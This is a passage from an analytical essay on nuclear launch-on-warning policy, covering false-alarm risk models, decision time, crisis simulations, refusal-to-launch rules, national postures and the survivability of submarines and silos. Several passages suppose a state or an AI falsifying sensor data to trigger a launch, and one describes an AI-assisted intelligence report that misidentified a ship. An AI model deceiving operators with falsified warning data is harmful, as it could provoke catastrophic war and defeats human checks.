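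These are historical estimates with very uncertain inputs. The alarm rates are Marsh's American counts, about thirty years old by then, which the model applies to both countries up to 2012. The model puts the most likely chance of a crisis at 2 per cent a year, based on one Cuban missile crisis in about fifty years, and assumes that each crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch after receiving a serious false warning. For calm periods the researchers had a single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, in which Russia did not launch. Their formula turns that into an average chance of one in three. For crises they had no cases, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

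The historical record is only a loose check on the estimate by Barrett and colleagues. They calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch would be surprising if the annual probability were above 0.08. At their estimate of 0.009 a year, the chance of at least one such launch in that time would have been about 28 per cent, so the record is consistent with that figure but also with a far lower one. They suspect that they overestimated the chances of a crisis and of nuclear terrorism, but that the total might still be too low because the model leaves out many kinds of failure. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to particular values.

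Other risk analysts are even more cautious. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* reports that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. It adds that often no one knows whether a proposed remedy would help or harm overall. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2013), where the model originated, called for studying how both measures affect the risk of deliberate war before recommending them.

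### A false alarm that someone keeps going

More time to decide helps with accidental false alarms because the signals tend to stop or to conflict with other evidence. A glint disappears as the sun moves, and a faulty circuit produces numbers that make no sense. But a deceiver can keep false missiles moving along plausible paths and prepare answers for the checks officers are likely to make.

In the formula, deception makes y, the average time officers need to expose a false warning, much longer. If y were 60 minutes, extending the decision time from 5 to 15 minutes would reduce the share of deceptions still undetected only from 92 to 78 per cent. If the deceiver controlled every source the officers could consult, the share would stay at 100 per cent however long they had.

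Waiting also changes which false alarms are left. Suppose 99 out of 100 false alarms are accidents, which officers resolve in 5 minutes on average, and one is a deception that never stops. After 5 minutes, about 36 accidents and the deception remain. After 15 minutes, about five accidents remain, and after 25 minutes probably none, but the deception is still there. Officers who have learned from experience that false alarms don't last could take the alarm's persistence as proof that it is real, in which case more time would make the deception more convincing.

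A deceiver can also wait for a crisis. With a 2 per cent yearly chance of a crisis lasting about three weeks, one is under way on about one day in 850. Barrett and colleagues assume that terrorists would not time a nuclear attack to coincide with a crisis, and they acknowledge that this may be wrong. In the base case, they estimate that nuclear terrorism causes 0.0006 false warnings a year at the highest level. If leaders would believe such warnings only in a crisis, the estimate falls to 0.0000008, mostly because a randomly timed attack would rarely coincide with one. A deceiver who waited for a crisis would remove that protection.

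The researchers also say that they may have neglected other ways an intelligent adversary would behave. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* mentions two: launching a non-nuclear rocket to fool the warning system, and mounting cyberattacks on warning or command systems. Barrett expects terrorism to cause fewer false alarms than ordinary faults do, but gives no estimate for a state, or an AI, that could falsify several data streams at once.

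### What each minute can add

More time helps if leaders know in advance what new evidence should arrive and who could have falsified it. The table shows the timing of a reported attack on the United States by land-based missiles with a 30-minute flight. The first three times come from Global Zero's and Marsh's timelines, and the last two come from the flight time and the two-minute launch procedure. The others are rough estimates.

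| Minutes after the supposed launch | New evidence | When the deceiver probably does not control it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites report hot plumes | The satellites, ground station and software are all sound |
| By 4 | Officers telephone the sensor sites and look at raw data | The calls and data bypass the falsified equipment |
| 5.5 to 9.5 | Northern radars detect the missiles, or fail to | The radars have their own line to the command post |
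| 10 to 20 | An ally reports what its sensors show, and the accused government answers a call | The ally analyses its own data, and the government gives details that others can check |
| About 15 | Any submarine missiles in the same report explode, or fail to | Almost always, because people near the targets would know |
| 28 | None: this is the last moment to launch missiles from silos | |
| 30 | The land-based missiles explode, or fail to | Almost always |

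The order is less favourable in Russia. Barrett imagines a Russian satellite detecting flares near the American missile fields before debris in orbit destroys it. Officers do not know whether it detected missiles, burning gas or sunlight, or whether someone sabotaged it. Working radars could show whether missiles were coming once any missiles should have risen above the horizon, which on Podvig's figures would be 13 to 15 minutes after launch, or as late as 20. If Russian leaders had to decide after 10 minutes, a little more time would give them no new evidence, but another ten minutes could give them the radar results.

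A predicted explosion that does not happen is the strongest evidence on the list. Suppose a report shows ten warheads, and each real warhead would have an 80% chance of exploding on time, independently of the others. If the attack were real, the chance that none exploded on time would be 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. Even a president who had put the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a real attack should, after no warhead exploded, put them at about 10,000 to 1 against. Real warheads could fail for a shared reason, such as a design fault, so the true odds would be less extreme. To maintain the deception, a deceiver would then need to cause an explosion or convince leaders that one had happened.

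Some of this evidence could arrive before the deadline for launching from silos. The false alarm of June 1980 showed submarine missiles first and land-based missiles later. If leaders had believed it, they could have expected the first explosions about 15 minutes after the alarm began, when the land-based missiles would still have been in flight. A careful deceiver would avoid this test by leaving submarine missiles out of the false report. Leaders then couldn't check for explosions until minute 30, two minutes after the deadline.

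### Where the extra minutes could come from

Submarine stand-off zones, areas near a rival's coast where countries agree not to send their missile submarines, would lengthen the flight of a real submarine missile. They would do much less against false data, because a deceiver can make a missile appear to rise from inside the zone. Leaders could treat such a report as suspicious, but they could not dismiss it. Barrett and colleagues warn that a state might use its rival's trust in the zone to prepare a surprise attack from within it. Both countries would therefore need a way to verify where the submarines were. Verification would also provide independent evidence in a crisis, but revealing the submarines' positions would make them easier to destroy.

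Earlier detection gives leaders more time without changing the missile's flight. Barrett suggests keeping American missile submarines in waters that Russian satellites can watch, once Russia has enough satellites. Russian officers could then dismiss a radar alarm like the one in 1995 more easily, because a real launch should have appeared on the satellites first. But if a deceiver controlled the satellite data, leaders would spend the added minutes looking at one false data stream, and the radars would confirm or contradict it no sooner than before.

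AI-assisted analysis could shorten the time needed to resolve an alarm. In the formula, halving y has the same effect as doubling w. If software reduced the average from 5 minutes to 2.5, a leader with 5 minutes to decide would find 14 per cent of accidental alarms unresolved instead of 37 per cent. This may be the easiest way to gain time, since it requires no agreement with a rival. However, Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to showing that AI is safe for such work. A deceiver would probably act in a crisis, when the software was working with the least familiar data, and false inputs might lead it to the wrong answer sooner.

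A recent mistake shows why checks from outside the software matter. In September 2026, CNN reported that an AI-assisted intelligence report had wrongly described a Chinese ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme to Iran. According to *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026), American aircraft were already in the air when human intelligence, which did not depend on the AI, exposed the error. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats the episode as a near miss between nuclear powers. However, nobody is reported to have planted the false information, and an interception at sea leaves more time for checking than a missile warning does.

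A leader can gain the most time by choosing a response during the warning but delaying its execution. The president would order officers to carry it out only after they had confirmed explosions on the ground. Execution would then depend on evidence from minute 30, which none of the other measures allows if the leader still intends to save the silos. Like riding out an attack, this risks losing those missiles.

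Whether a deceiver can exploit a delayed launch order depends largely on its wording. If the order lapses unless officers confirm an explosion, a deceiver cannot turn it into a launch by cutting the president's communications. But if officers must carry it out unless the president cancels it, cutting those communications could be enough to start a war.

### What people do with the time they have

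Leaders also need to be able to use the evidence that reaches them. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that existing AI systems could contribute to nuclear war. They fear that AI will amplify blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with a "firehose of information" during a crisis.

Too many reports could use up the extra time. A leader who needs half a minute to take in each report can deal with 30 of them in 15 minutes and 60 in 30 minutes. But if AI systems tripled the number of reports while the time only doubled, the leader would miss more of them than before. An adversary could also deliberately add more reports. In the talk *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) listed an adversary's use of AI to expose decision-makers to disinformation as a subject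 that needs research.

The worry is plausible, but more information has also exposed false alarms. Officers recognized the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they could check data beyond what was on the main screens. A few sources chosen in advance for their independence would probably help a president more than a long briefing that combines everything available. AI could help keep a briefing short, but the president would then depend on the AI's choice of what to leave out.

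Researchers have used simulations to study how people decide under this kind of pressure. In the "Nuclear Biscuit", named after the card that carries the president's authentication codes, participants wear a virtual-reality headset and play a US president who learns of an incoming attack. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg designed it. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. The president has 15 minutes to choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, as IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World* describes. (IFSH is Kütt's institute in Hamburg.)

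Kütt told the Guardian's Julian Borger that the great majority of participants up to that point had chosen one of the three strikes offered. Borger also tried the simulation and rejected all three. According to ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Borger instead ordered an attack on Russia's remaining arsenal, but only after the first missiles had landed and someone had confirmed that the attack was real. Advisers suggested delegating launch authority to the vice president in case the president was dead by then. Borger had therefore decided at once but delayed the attack.

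Weiner (2024), in *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis*, describes the research as one experiment and two controlled observations. Weiner says the results cast doubt on whether any US president would decide as rationally as nuclear policy assumes. However, the participants were students and policy professionals, not presidents, and they knew that the crisis in their headsets wasn't real. The 15-minute limit is also generous by some estimates. QOSHE's *When it comes to nukes and AI* puts the president's time after the briefing at two or three minutes at most. A simulation with a fixed limit also cannot show whether people would choose differently if they had longer.

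The options available may also influence the decision. Weiner, Paul Slovic, Kütt and two colleagues have written a manuscript on how the set of choices affects decisions in a nuclear crisis. It is on the reading list in The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a survey of 2,957 American adults, shows one way a menu of options can affect choices. Participants considered an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They could continue the war or end it sooner with a nuclear strike. The researchers varied the expected American deaths from 100 to 40,000, with one version that gave no number, and told each participant that the strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. Later, every participant saw both strikes alongside the option of continuing the war.

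Support for a nuclear strike grew as expected American losses rose. Some people who were appalled by a strike also accepted it as a "lesser evil" once they could compare it with one that would kill millions. According to Scientific American, the scenario resembles one in an earlier study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, in which about 56 per cent of participants approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 people and 48 per cent approved of a larger one.

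Neither survey tested a warning of nuclear attack, so the percentages cannot predict what a president would do after one. The comparison effect is still relevant, because a list of strikes that would kill from 5 to 45 million people could make the smallest look moderate. A deceiver who has falsified the warning gains from a menu that contains only strikes, since every choice on it is a mistake. Military planners could add "wait for confirmed impact" to the menu and have presidents rehearse choosing it. This would give a deceived president at least one correct option, although it would not lengthen a missile's flight.

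## What does a state gain and lose by refusing to launch on warning?

If a state will not launch on the basis of sensor reports, falsifying them cannot directly cause a launch. A leader who will retaliate only after a nuclear explosion can wait to see whether the predicted impact occurs, and an explosion is the hardest evidence of attack to fake.

A false warning could still do indirect harm, for instance by leading a government to raise its alert level and frighten its rival. If the warning is true, the state loses some missiles it could have launched before they were hit, although launching them would not have stopped the warheads already in flight.

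### Launching only after an explosion

The idea of refusing to launch on warning is nearly as old as nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s, General Bernard Schriever told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that planned infrared satellites would let the United States launch on warning. A witness recalled that McNamara was furious. He replied that the country would never do so while he was secretary and John F. Kennedy was president, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type, to ensure enough survived an attack (National Security Archive, 2019). An earlier White House study had also questioned whether the country should fire missiles on a warning system's evidence alone, because missiles, unlike bombers, could not be recalled.

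Alan Phillips, a retired physician who had done radar research for the British army, helped to turn this refusal into an operating rule. Phillips, in *Ploughshares working paper 02-1*, called for a clear policy against launch on warning. Later, Phillips and Starr (2006), in *Change "Launch on Warning" Policy*, proposed "Retaliatory Launch Only After Detonation", which works as follows:

1. When sensors report an attack, the leader may authorise retaliation. Launch crews then complete every step except the last.
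2. If detectors report a nuclear explosion at the predicted time of arrival, every surviving silo launches immediately.
3. If that time passes without an explosion, the crews return to peacetime readiness.

The United States already has satellites that detect nuclear explosions. Under the proposal, their signals would go straight to the silos as well as to the command centres, so an attacker could not prevent an authorised retaliation by destroying the command centres. Russia has a similar system, Perimeter, which is a backup for sending launch orders. Phillips and Starr, in *Eliminate Launch on Warning*, describe three conditions for its use, which together rule out launch on warning: the leadership has given preliminary authorisation, its communications have failed completely, and several types of sensor report nuclear explosions.

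A state could adopt the rule alone, by executive order and with fairly small technical changes. Phillips and Starr estimate that this would halve the risk of a war caused by a false warning, and that the risk would fall to zero if both the United States and Russia adopted the rule. The first figure assumes that the two countries are equally likely to launch by mistake, which may be wrong because Russian leaders have less time to decide. The second assumes that nobody mistakes something else for an explosion or fakes one.

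Waiting for a nuclear explosion before launching also has a military weakness. In 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the American silos to stop the missiles from getting out. Launching would then become difficult as soon as the first explosion permitted it. The planners thought "fire on warning" was the best military answer but considered it politically unacceptable.

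A newer proposal relies on a delayed launch order, which the president could cancel or change if the warning proved false. Retired Admiral James Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander, called it "decide under attack". In the version that Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues propose in *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023), officers could still carry out the order if the president died or lost communications. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might falsify several systems to provoke the order and then cut communications, but they argue that the delay would help and that other ways of reaching the forces should still work if no real attack had taken place. They would also accept further agreement between sensors as evidence. Phillips and Starr's older rule accepts only an explosion, so it is harder to exploit with false sensor data.

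### The case for keeping the option

American officials have long valued launch on warning for the doubt it creates. Ronald Reagan's directive on nuclear war planning said that the United States would not rely on it irrevocably, but wanted Soviet planners to feel "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond". The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* likewise keeps the capability but says that the country "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". A study by IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, argues that a credible ability to launch promptly complicates an adversary's plans.

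Adam Lowther and Derek Williams make a more detailed case in War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*. They argue that a Russian leader planning a first strike cannot know whether the warheads will hit missiles or empty silos, because the United States might launch before they arrive. If American missiles could not launch promptly, Russia could also attack in waves, using satellites to find the surviving silos before firing at them again.

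An attacker could save many warheads by checking the damage from a first salvo before firing again. The United States has 450 silos. If each attacking warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, firing two at every silo takes 900 warheads and destroys 96 per cent of the silos on average. Firing one at each silo and then one more at each survivor achieves the same result with about 540 warheads (450 plus 90), if satellites judge the damage perfectly.

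But this argument applies to taking missiles off alert, not to waiting for an explosion. Under Phillips and Starr's rule, the surviving missiles would launch within minutes of the first wave, and the second wave would hit empty silos. The War on the Rocks article treats the two policies as one because, it argues, only taking missiles off alert could prove that a state had given up launching on warning. That is a fair point about proof, but a state can avoid launching on a false warning without proving anything to its rival.

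*Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, argues that submarines already provide the deterrent. A rational Russian government would expect them to retaliate, while an irrational one would not care whether the silo missiles were on alert. But this argument overlooks that a rational leader could wrongly believe Russia had found the submarines. Launch on warning gives some insurance against that mistake if the warning is timely and accurate.

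Old evidence suggests that an order to launch on warning might not arrive in time. A Pentagon report from mid-1981 covered an attack that began with submarine missiles. Officers would have had 3.5 minutes between the first launch and strikes on the command system, and no combination of equipment and procedures would have let them assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the orders that quickly. The Reagan administration then pushed for better command systems, but how well the present ones would perform is secret.

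In a crisis, a leader who expects to lose vulnerable missiles may be tempted to use them first. Podvig explains that launch on warning reduces this temptation, because the leader could wait for a warning and still launch even the most exposed missiles before they were hit. This matters most to a state that depends heavily on silos.

The option to launch on warning also requires the leader to trust the warning system to report a real attack. Falcone and colleagues think a major nuclear power is more likely to falsify warning data to hide real missiles than to show false ones. A leader who feared this could not count on launching the missiles in silos before they were destroyed, and might again be tempted to strike first. The possibility of falsified data therefore reduces the option's benefit and increases its danger.

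The option to launch on warning can also make a rival more anxious. K. Wayne Smith, who worked for the National Security Council under Richard Nixon, thought it might encourage one side to act rashly in a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that American plans for "damage limitation", which means destroying as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible before they launch, give Russia and China a reason to launch sooner. If the United States dropped these plans, its rivals would have less need to launch on warning.

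Lowther and Williams also point out that in every known false alarm, another safeguard caught the mistake. They compare the safeguards to a stack of Swiss cheese slices in which no hole goes all the way through, and add that all the examples are decades old. However, Phillips and Starr report that the American government has kept information about false warnings secret since 1985, so the lack of recent examples proves little. Falcone and colleagues use the same comparison to argue the opposite, because they think the pressure to launch in time encourages people to trust the first slice, early warning, too much. The record also provides little evidence about how the safeguards would work against a deceiver, who would look for a way to get past all of them.

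In April 2015, two retired generals called for an end to launch on warning. James Cartwright had led US Strategic Command, and Vladimir Dvorkin had headed the research institute of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces. According to Common Dreams' *U.S. and Russian Generals Call for Reducing the Risk of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, they argued that giving it up would not weaken deterrence because both countries had forces designed to withstand a first strike. They judged that the risk of launching on warning "far exceeds its value", especially during high tension. Their experience gives this judgement weight, but it depends on how many weapons and commanders would actually survive.

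In answer to other objections, the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that allies who doubt American protection doubt whether the United States would retaliate for them, not how quickly. It adds that submarine missiles are accurate enough to hit the targets assigned to silo missiles. The silos would still draw enemy warheads, since an attacker would have to target them whether or not their missiles could launch promptly. On the claim that a president should have every option, Cartwright told the Senate that the pressure to launch under attack "severely hobbles presidential decision making".

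Critics offer two explanations for why the United States has kept the option to launch on warning. An article from the Arms Control Association argues that the reason is Strategic Command's determination to cover every assigned target, since 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea should be enough for deterrence. The Union of Concerned Scientists suspects that the Air Force also wants to show that its missiles matter. Outsiders cannot check either explanation against the war plans.

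Suppose the option to launch on warning adds a yearly chance m of a mistaken launch and reduces the yearly chance of a deliberate first strike by d. If either event would lead to a full nuclear war, the option makes war less likely only when d is greater than m. If m were one in 10,000, the option would have to prevent more than one first strike every 10,000 years on average. For a state with submarines safely at sea, d is probably very small. Someone who could falsify data from both kinds of sensor might make m much larger. Nobody can measure either figure well, but the case for refusing to launch on warning gets stronger as falsification gets easier.

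### Four strengths of refusal

Some ways of refusing to launch on warning would hold up much better during an alarm than others. The times in the last column are rough inferences, since no state publishes them.

| Form of refusal | What changes | What a rival learns | Time a leader would need to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private intention | The leader resolves to wait | Nothing | Seconds |
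| Public declaration | The leader promises to wait | The promise, but not whether it is sincere | Seconds |
| Removal from war plans and exercises | Staff no longer prepare the option, and crews no longer practise it | Perhaps a change in exercises | Minutes or longer |
| Physical inability | The missiles cannot launch promptly | A lot or a little, depending on the method | Hours or longer |

McNamara's private refusal did not stop the Air Force from building a force that could launch on warning. In the autumn of 1962, the Air Force secretary told Kennedy that the first twenty Minuteman missiles would be able to launch within thirty seconds once on normal alert. Public statements have also been unreliable guides to practice. In May 1970, an American arms negotiator assured the Soviet side that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird hoped no administration would ever adopt launch on warning. Bruce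 Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, remembered practising launching on warning a hundred times.

Podvig explains that a decision not to launch on warning offers little protection because it leaves the missiles and procedures as they were, so leaders could easily reverse it "in real time" if a warning seemed serious enough. Good relations with the supposed attacker would not necessarily prevent this, because a severe warning can immediately change how leaders see those relations. Someone trying to deceive them could exploit this by reporting a very large attack. Stanislav Petrov found it easy to doubt a warning of five missiles, but a president who had calmly resolved to wait might not do so if the screens showed five hundred.

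Existing procedures make this even harder. General Lee Butler, the last commander of Strategic Air Command, said that planners had "powerfully biased" the process towards launching before the first warhead arrived.

Another problem with public declarations is that the meaning of "launch under attack" is disputed. According to Phillips and Starr, Russian experts use the phrase for retaliation after explosions. The Canadian Pugwash Group, a peace organisation, complains that American spokespeople have sometimes denied a policy of launch on warning by saying that the policy is launch under attack, as if the two were different. A useful declaration would therefore say plainly that the state will not launch before a confirmed nuclear explosion.

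Removing launch on warning from war plans would go further. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) lists launching on warning and counterattacking after absorbing a strike as separate contingencies for American forces. Without the first, advisers would have no prepared early launch to offer, and crews would lose the habit of carrying one out. The Federation of American Scientists (1998) noted that the change would also remove a reason for keeping missiles on alert, since the Pentagon could no longer say that its orders require the option at every minute.

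But a president might still order the counterattack plan to begin early. To prevent that, officers would need instructions not to carry out a launch order until someone had confirmed an explosion, which would limit the president's current authority to launch without anyone else's agreement. Phillips and Starr's rule has a similar weakness, because a president could create it by executive order and suspend it the same way during an alarm. Physical barriers would be harder to override, though they have other problems.

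The one advantage of the weaker forms of refusal is that a rival cannot verify them, so it still has to worry that its attack would hit empty silos. Phillips and Starr prefer an unverified change for this reason. But the rival also gets no reassurance and has less reason to adopt the same policy.

### What the five states do now

The table shows the position in late 2026.

| State | Launch on warning | What is secret |
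|---|---|---|
| United States | Keeps the option but says it does not rely on it | The war plans and the evidence a launch would require |
| Russia | Almost certainly has the option | How far its plans depend on it |
| Britain | No known option | The exact readiness of its submarines |
| France | No known option | The exact readiness of its submarines and aircraft |
| China | Appears to be developing the option | Whether it is in force, and how officers would confirm a warning |

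The 2022 review is still the latest full public statement of American policy. It says that the forces can withstand an initial attack and that the president would have time to deliberate fully in the most plausible scenarios. In March 2026, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators there would be no new posture review because the one from 2018 was sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. Colby is instead leading a less formal "nuclear strategy review" and reportedly wants less emphasis on damage limitation. The Arms Control Association's description of that strategy review mentions no decision on launching under attack.

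Russia's nuclear doctrine, as revised in November 2024, lists reliable data on a ballistic-missile attack among the conditions that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. The doctrine therefore allows Russia to launch on warning but does not commit it to doing so. The National Security Archive reads remarks that Vladimir Putin made in October 2018 as a strong sign that Russia has a launch-on-warning posture. Russia also has more reason than the United States to want one. In 2016, the Union of Concerned Scientists reported that most of the Russian warheads on high alert were thought to be on missiles in silos. Russian officials sometimes prefer to emphasize their ability to retaliate after an attack. Hiroshima Prefecture's annual report on nuclear weapons (2026) records that in July 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev reminded Donald Trump of the "Dead Hand", a nickname for Russia's Perimeter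 retaliation system.

Britain and France can do without launch on warning because they have no missiles in silos to save. Both keep missile submarines on continuous patrol, at lower readiness than American and Russian forces, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(7) De-alerting or Measures for Maximizing Decision Time* (2024). Firing early does not protect a submarine that an attacker cannot find. France also has nuclear-armed aircraft, which are vulnerable on the ground but could take off on a warning and turn back if it proved false. In their Northwood Declaration of July 2025, the two countries said that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. That pledge depends on their willingness to respond and on the survival of a few submarines, not on launching quickly.

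China seems to be moving towards keeping its missiles on alert. In 2016, it still stored its warheads separately from its missiles, but some military officers had begun to argue for putting weapons on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought the officers were worried about accurate American nuclear and conventional weapons, and about American missile defences. The fewer missiles survive a first strike, the easier it is for defences to stop the rest. Richter and Tom add that a 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University treats rapid response and high alert for land-based missiles as requirements for developing the force, and barely mentions false alarms.

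The Pentagon calls the new posture "early warning counterstrike". In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Gebara (2026) described a Chinese "policy shift" towards it. Beijing has not confirmed this. A Chinese policy paper mentions only improving early warning, rapid response and the survival of nuclear forces, which the Arms Control Association notes does not confirm the Pentagon's claim of progress towards the capability. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, warned in 2024 that higher readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely.

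China told the United Nations in October 2025 that its promise never to use nuclear weapons first would not change. Launching on a true warning would arguably keep that promise, because the other side would already have fired. But if the warning were false, China would be using nuclear weapons first, even though its leaders believed they were retaliating.

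## Would enough weapons and commanders survive for waiting to be safe?

A state can safely wait for an explosion only if a first strike would leave it with enough weapons, someone authorized to order their use, and a way to send the order to the crews. Published estimates show fairly well whether enough weapons would survive. Much less is public about whether commanders and communications would, and losing either could make all the surviving weapons useless at once.

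### How each kind of weapon survives

A silo's thick concrete protects its missile, but the silo cannot move and its location is known. Under the assumptions used earlier, two accurate warheads fired at each of the 450 American silos would destroy about 96 per cent of them. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* that the Air Force is considering pre-cast concrete silos for its next missile. These would presumably be cheaper but weaker. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* argues that precise non-nuclear weapons now threaten silos too. A state that plans to wait should probably assume that it would lose its silo missiles.

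Bombers survive by leaving their bases before the attack arrives. American bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, so crews would have to load the weapons first. Since 2019, bomber crews have practised scattering to smaller airfields, some in Canada. Kristensen and colleagues point out that an enemy with enough long-range weapons could hit several of these airfields at once. Cheap weapons can also hit aircraft on the ground. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, describes Operation Spider's Web, in which Ukraine attacked Russian strategic bombers with drones.

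Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. Crews can hide these launchers under netting, in tunnels or beneath bridges, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. At least five Russian divisions have a laser called Peresvet to cover their movements, possibly by blinding spy satellites, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). An enemy would have to find nearly all the launchers and hit them within minutes or hours of one another. That is much easier in peacetime. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale) points out that both countries then keep their launchers in garrisons, where they are as exposed as silos.

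Submarines at sea are the hardest to find, because seawater blocks radar and most other ways of detecting things at a distance. Sound travels well in water, but modern submarines are very quiet. Nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither has detected the other, as a British and a French one did in 2009 (Stefanick 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*).

Where a submarine patrols matters almost as much as how quiet it is. American boats patrol alone in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, where an enemy would struggle even to begin a search. Russian and Chinese boats are easier to detect and would have to pass the sensors of American allies to reach the open ocean. They mostly stay in bastions, which are waters near home that their own aircraft, ships and seabed sensors can protect. Russia's bastions are probably in the Barents and Kara seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and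 China's in the South China and Yellow seas. An enemy could defeat this protection by getting attack submarines into the bastion or by following each boat from port.

### Counting what would be left

If an attack destroyed every American silo, every bomber base and every submarine in port, the submarines at sea would still carry about 720 to 900 warheads. The United States has 14 missile submarines, and 8 to 10 are usually at sea with about 90 warheads each. (The Congressional Research Service counts around 1,000 warheads on 12 operational boats, or about 83 per boat.) Each 90-kiloton warhead on these submarines is about six times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

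Only four or five of the boats at sea are thought to be on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, with 360 to 450 warheads between them. The others would need hours or days to reach full alert. That delay would keep them out of a launch on warning, but it matters much less to a state that plans to retaliate only after the first explosions.

The same calculation gives very different results for Russia and China.

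| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines at sea | 8 to 10 | 2 (assumed) | 1 |
| Warheads on each | about 90 | about 64 | 12 |
| Warheads left | 720 to 900 | about 130 | 12 |

The Russian column is a rough estimate. Russia has about 704 warheads on submarine missiles, and Stefanick counts eleven submarines from 2023 figures, for an average of 64 warheads each. The Chinese column assumes one warhead per missile and relies on the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which describes near-continuous patrols by submarines with up to 12 missiles each. China may sometimes have a second submarine at sea. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that China has launched its seventh and eighth submarines of this class, and that satellite images from early 2026 showed six at bases and shipyards.

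Russia depends more on land-based missiles, which carry about half of its 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, compared with about a quarter of the American ones. If 50 of its mobile Yars missiles leave their garrisons and survive, they could carry up to 150 warheads, which would more than double the Russian total in the table. Russia's ability to wait therefore depends heavily on whether it has had time during a crisis to disperse its mobile missiles.

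China's position is worse. A surprise attack that worked perfectly would leave it 12 warheads, about 2 per cent of the 601 that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counts with its operational forces. American missile defences might then stop most of those. Pimpale gives the United States 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If it fired three or four at each warhead, and each shot was independent, the chance that at least one warhead got through would be only about even. Decoys would improve China's odds. A defence of the same size would make almost no difference against 720 American warheads.

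These numbers help explain why Chinese officers might want to launch on warning while American leaders have much less need to. How many warheads are enough remains uncertain, and even China's 12 could be enough if the possible loss of one city would deter a rival.

### Finding one submarine and tracking them all

Finding a submarine takes longer than the size of the search area suggests, because the submarine can move into water that the hunter has already checked. Suppose a sensor could sweep the whole area once in time T, and the submarine moves at random. The standard formula for the chance of having found it by time t is

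P(found) = 1 − e^(−t/T).

After searching for as long as one full sweep of the area would take, the hunter has a 63 per cent chance of finding its target. Reaching 95 per cent takes three times as long, and reaching 99 per cent takes 4.6 times as long. Stefanick adds that false alarms would slow the search further, since the hunter has to investigate them.

A disarming strike requires the attacker to find every ballistic missile submarine. If an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of locating each of ten submarines, the chance of locating all ten would be about 60 per cent (0.95^10), leaving a 40 per cent chance that at least one escaped. One American ballistic missile submarine carries about 90 warheads.

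The attacker must then keep track of all ten submarines until its weapons arrive. If each trail had a 5 per cent chance of breaking on any given day, all ten would last a day about 60 per cent of the time, but a week only about 3 per cent of the time. Tracking software can also join several false detections into a plausible path, and Stefanick says that these false tracks look the same as real ones. An attacker might believe it was following ten submarines when two of the tracks were false and two real submarines were somewhere else.

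These figures assume that each submarine's chance of escape is independent of the others'. A stolen patrol plan or a major advance in sensors could expose many submarines at once, much as one intrusion into a processing centre can falsify several data streams.

Something close to this happened in the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled being able to "do a body count" of Soviet missile submarines and know exactly where they were. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China, whose boats have become quieter. The US Navy also has fewer nuclear attack submarines to hunt them with. It had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

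The defender can also hunt the submarines that are hunting its missile submarines. If both sides search at random, the chance that the defender makes the first detection is its detection rate divided by the sum of the two sides' rates. A defender with enough seabed sensors to detect intruders three times as fast as the intruders detect missile submarines will therefore make the first detection 75 per cent of the time. A missile submarine can also lead a possible pursuer past those sensors, a manoeuvre that CIA analysts called "delousing".

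### Will AI expose hidden forces?

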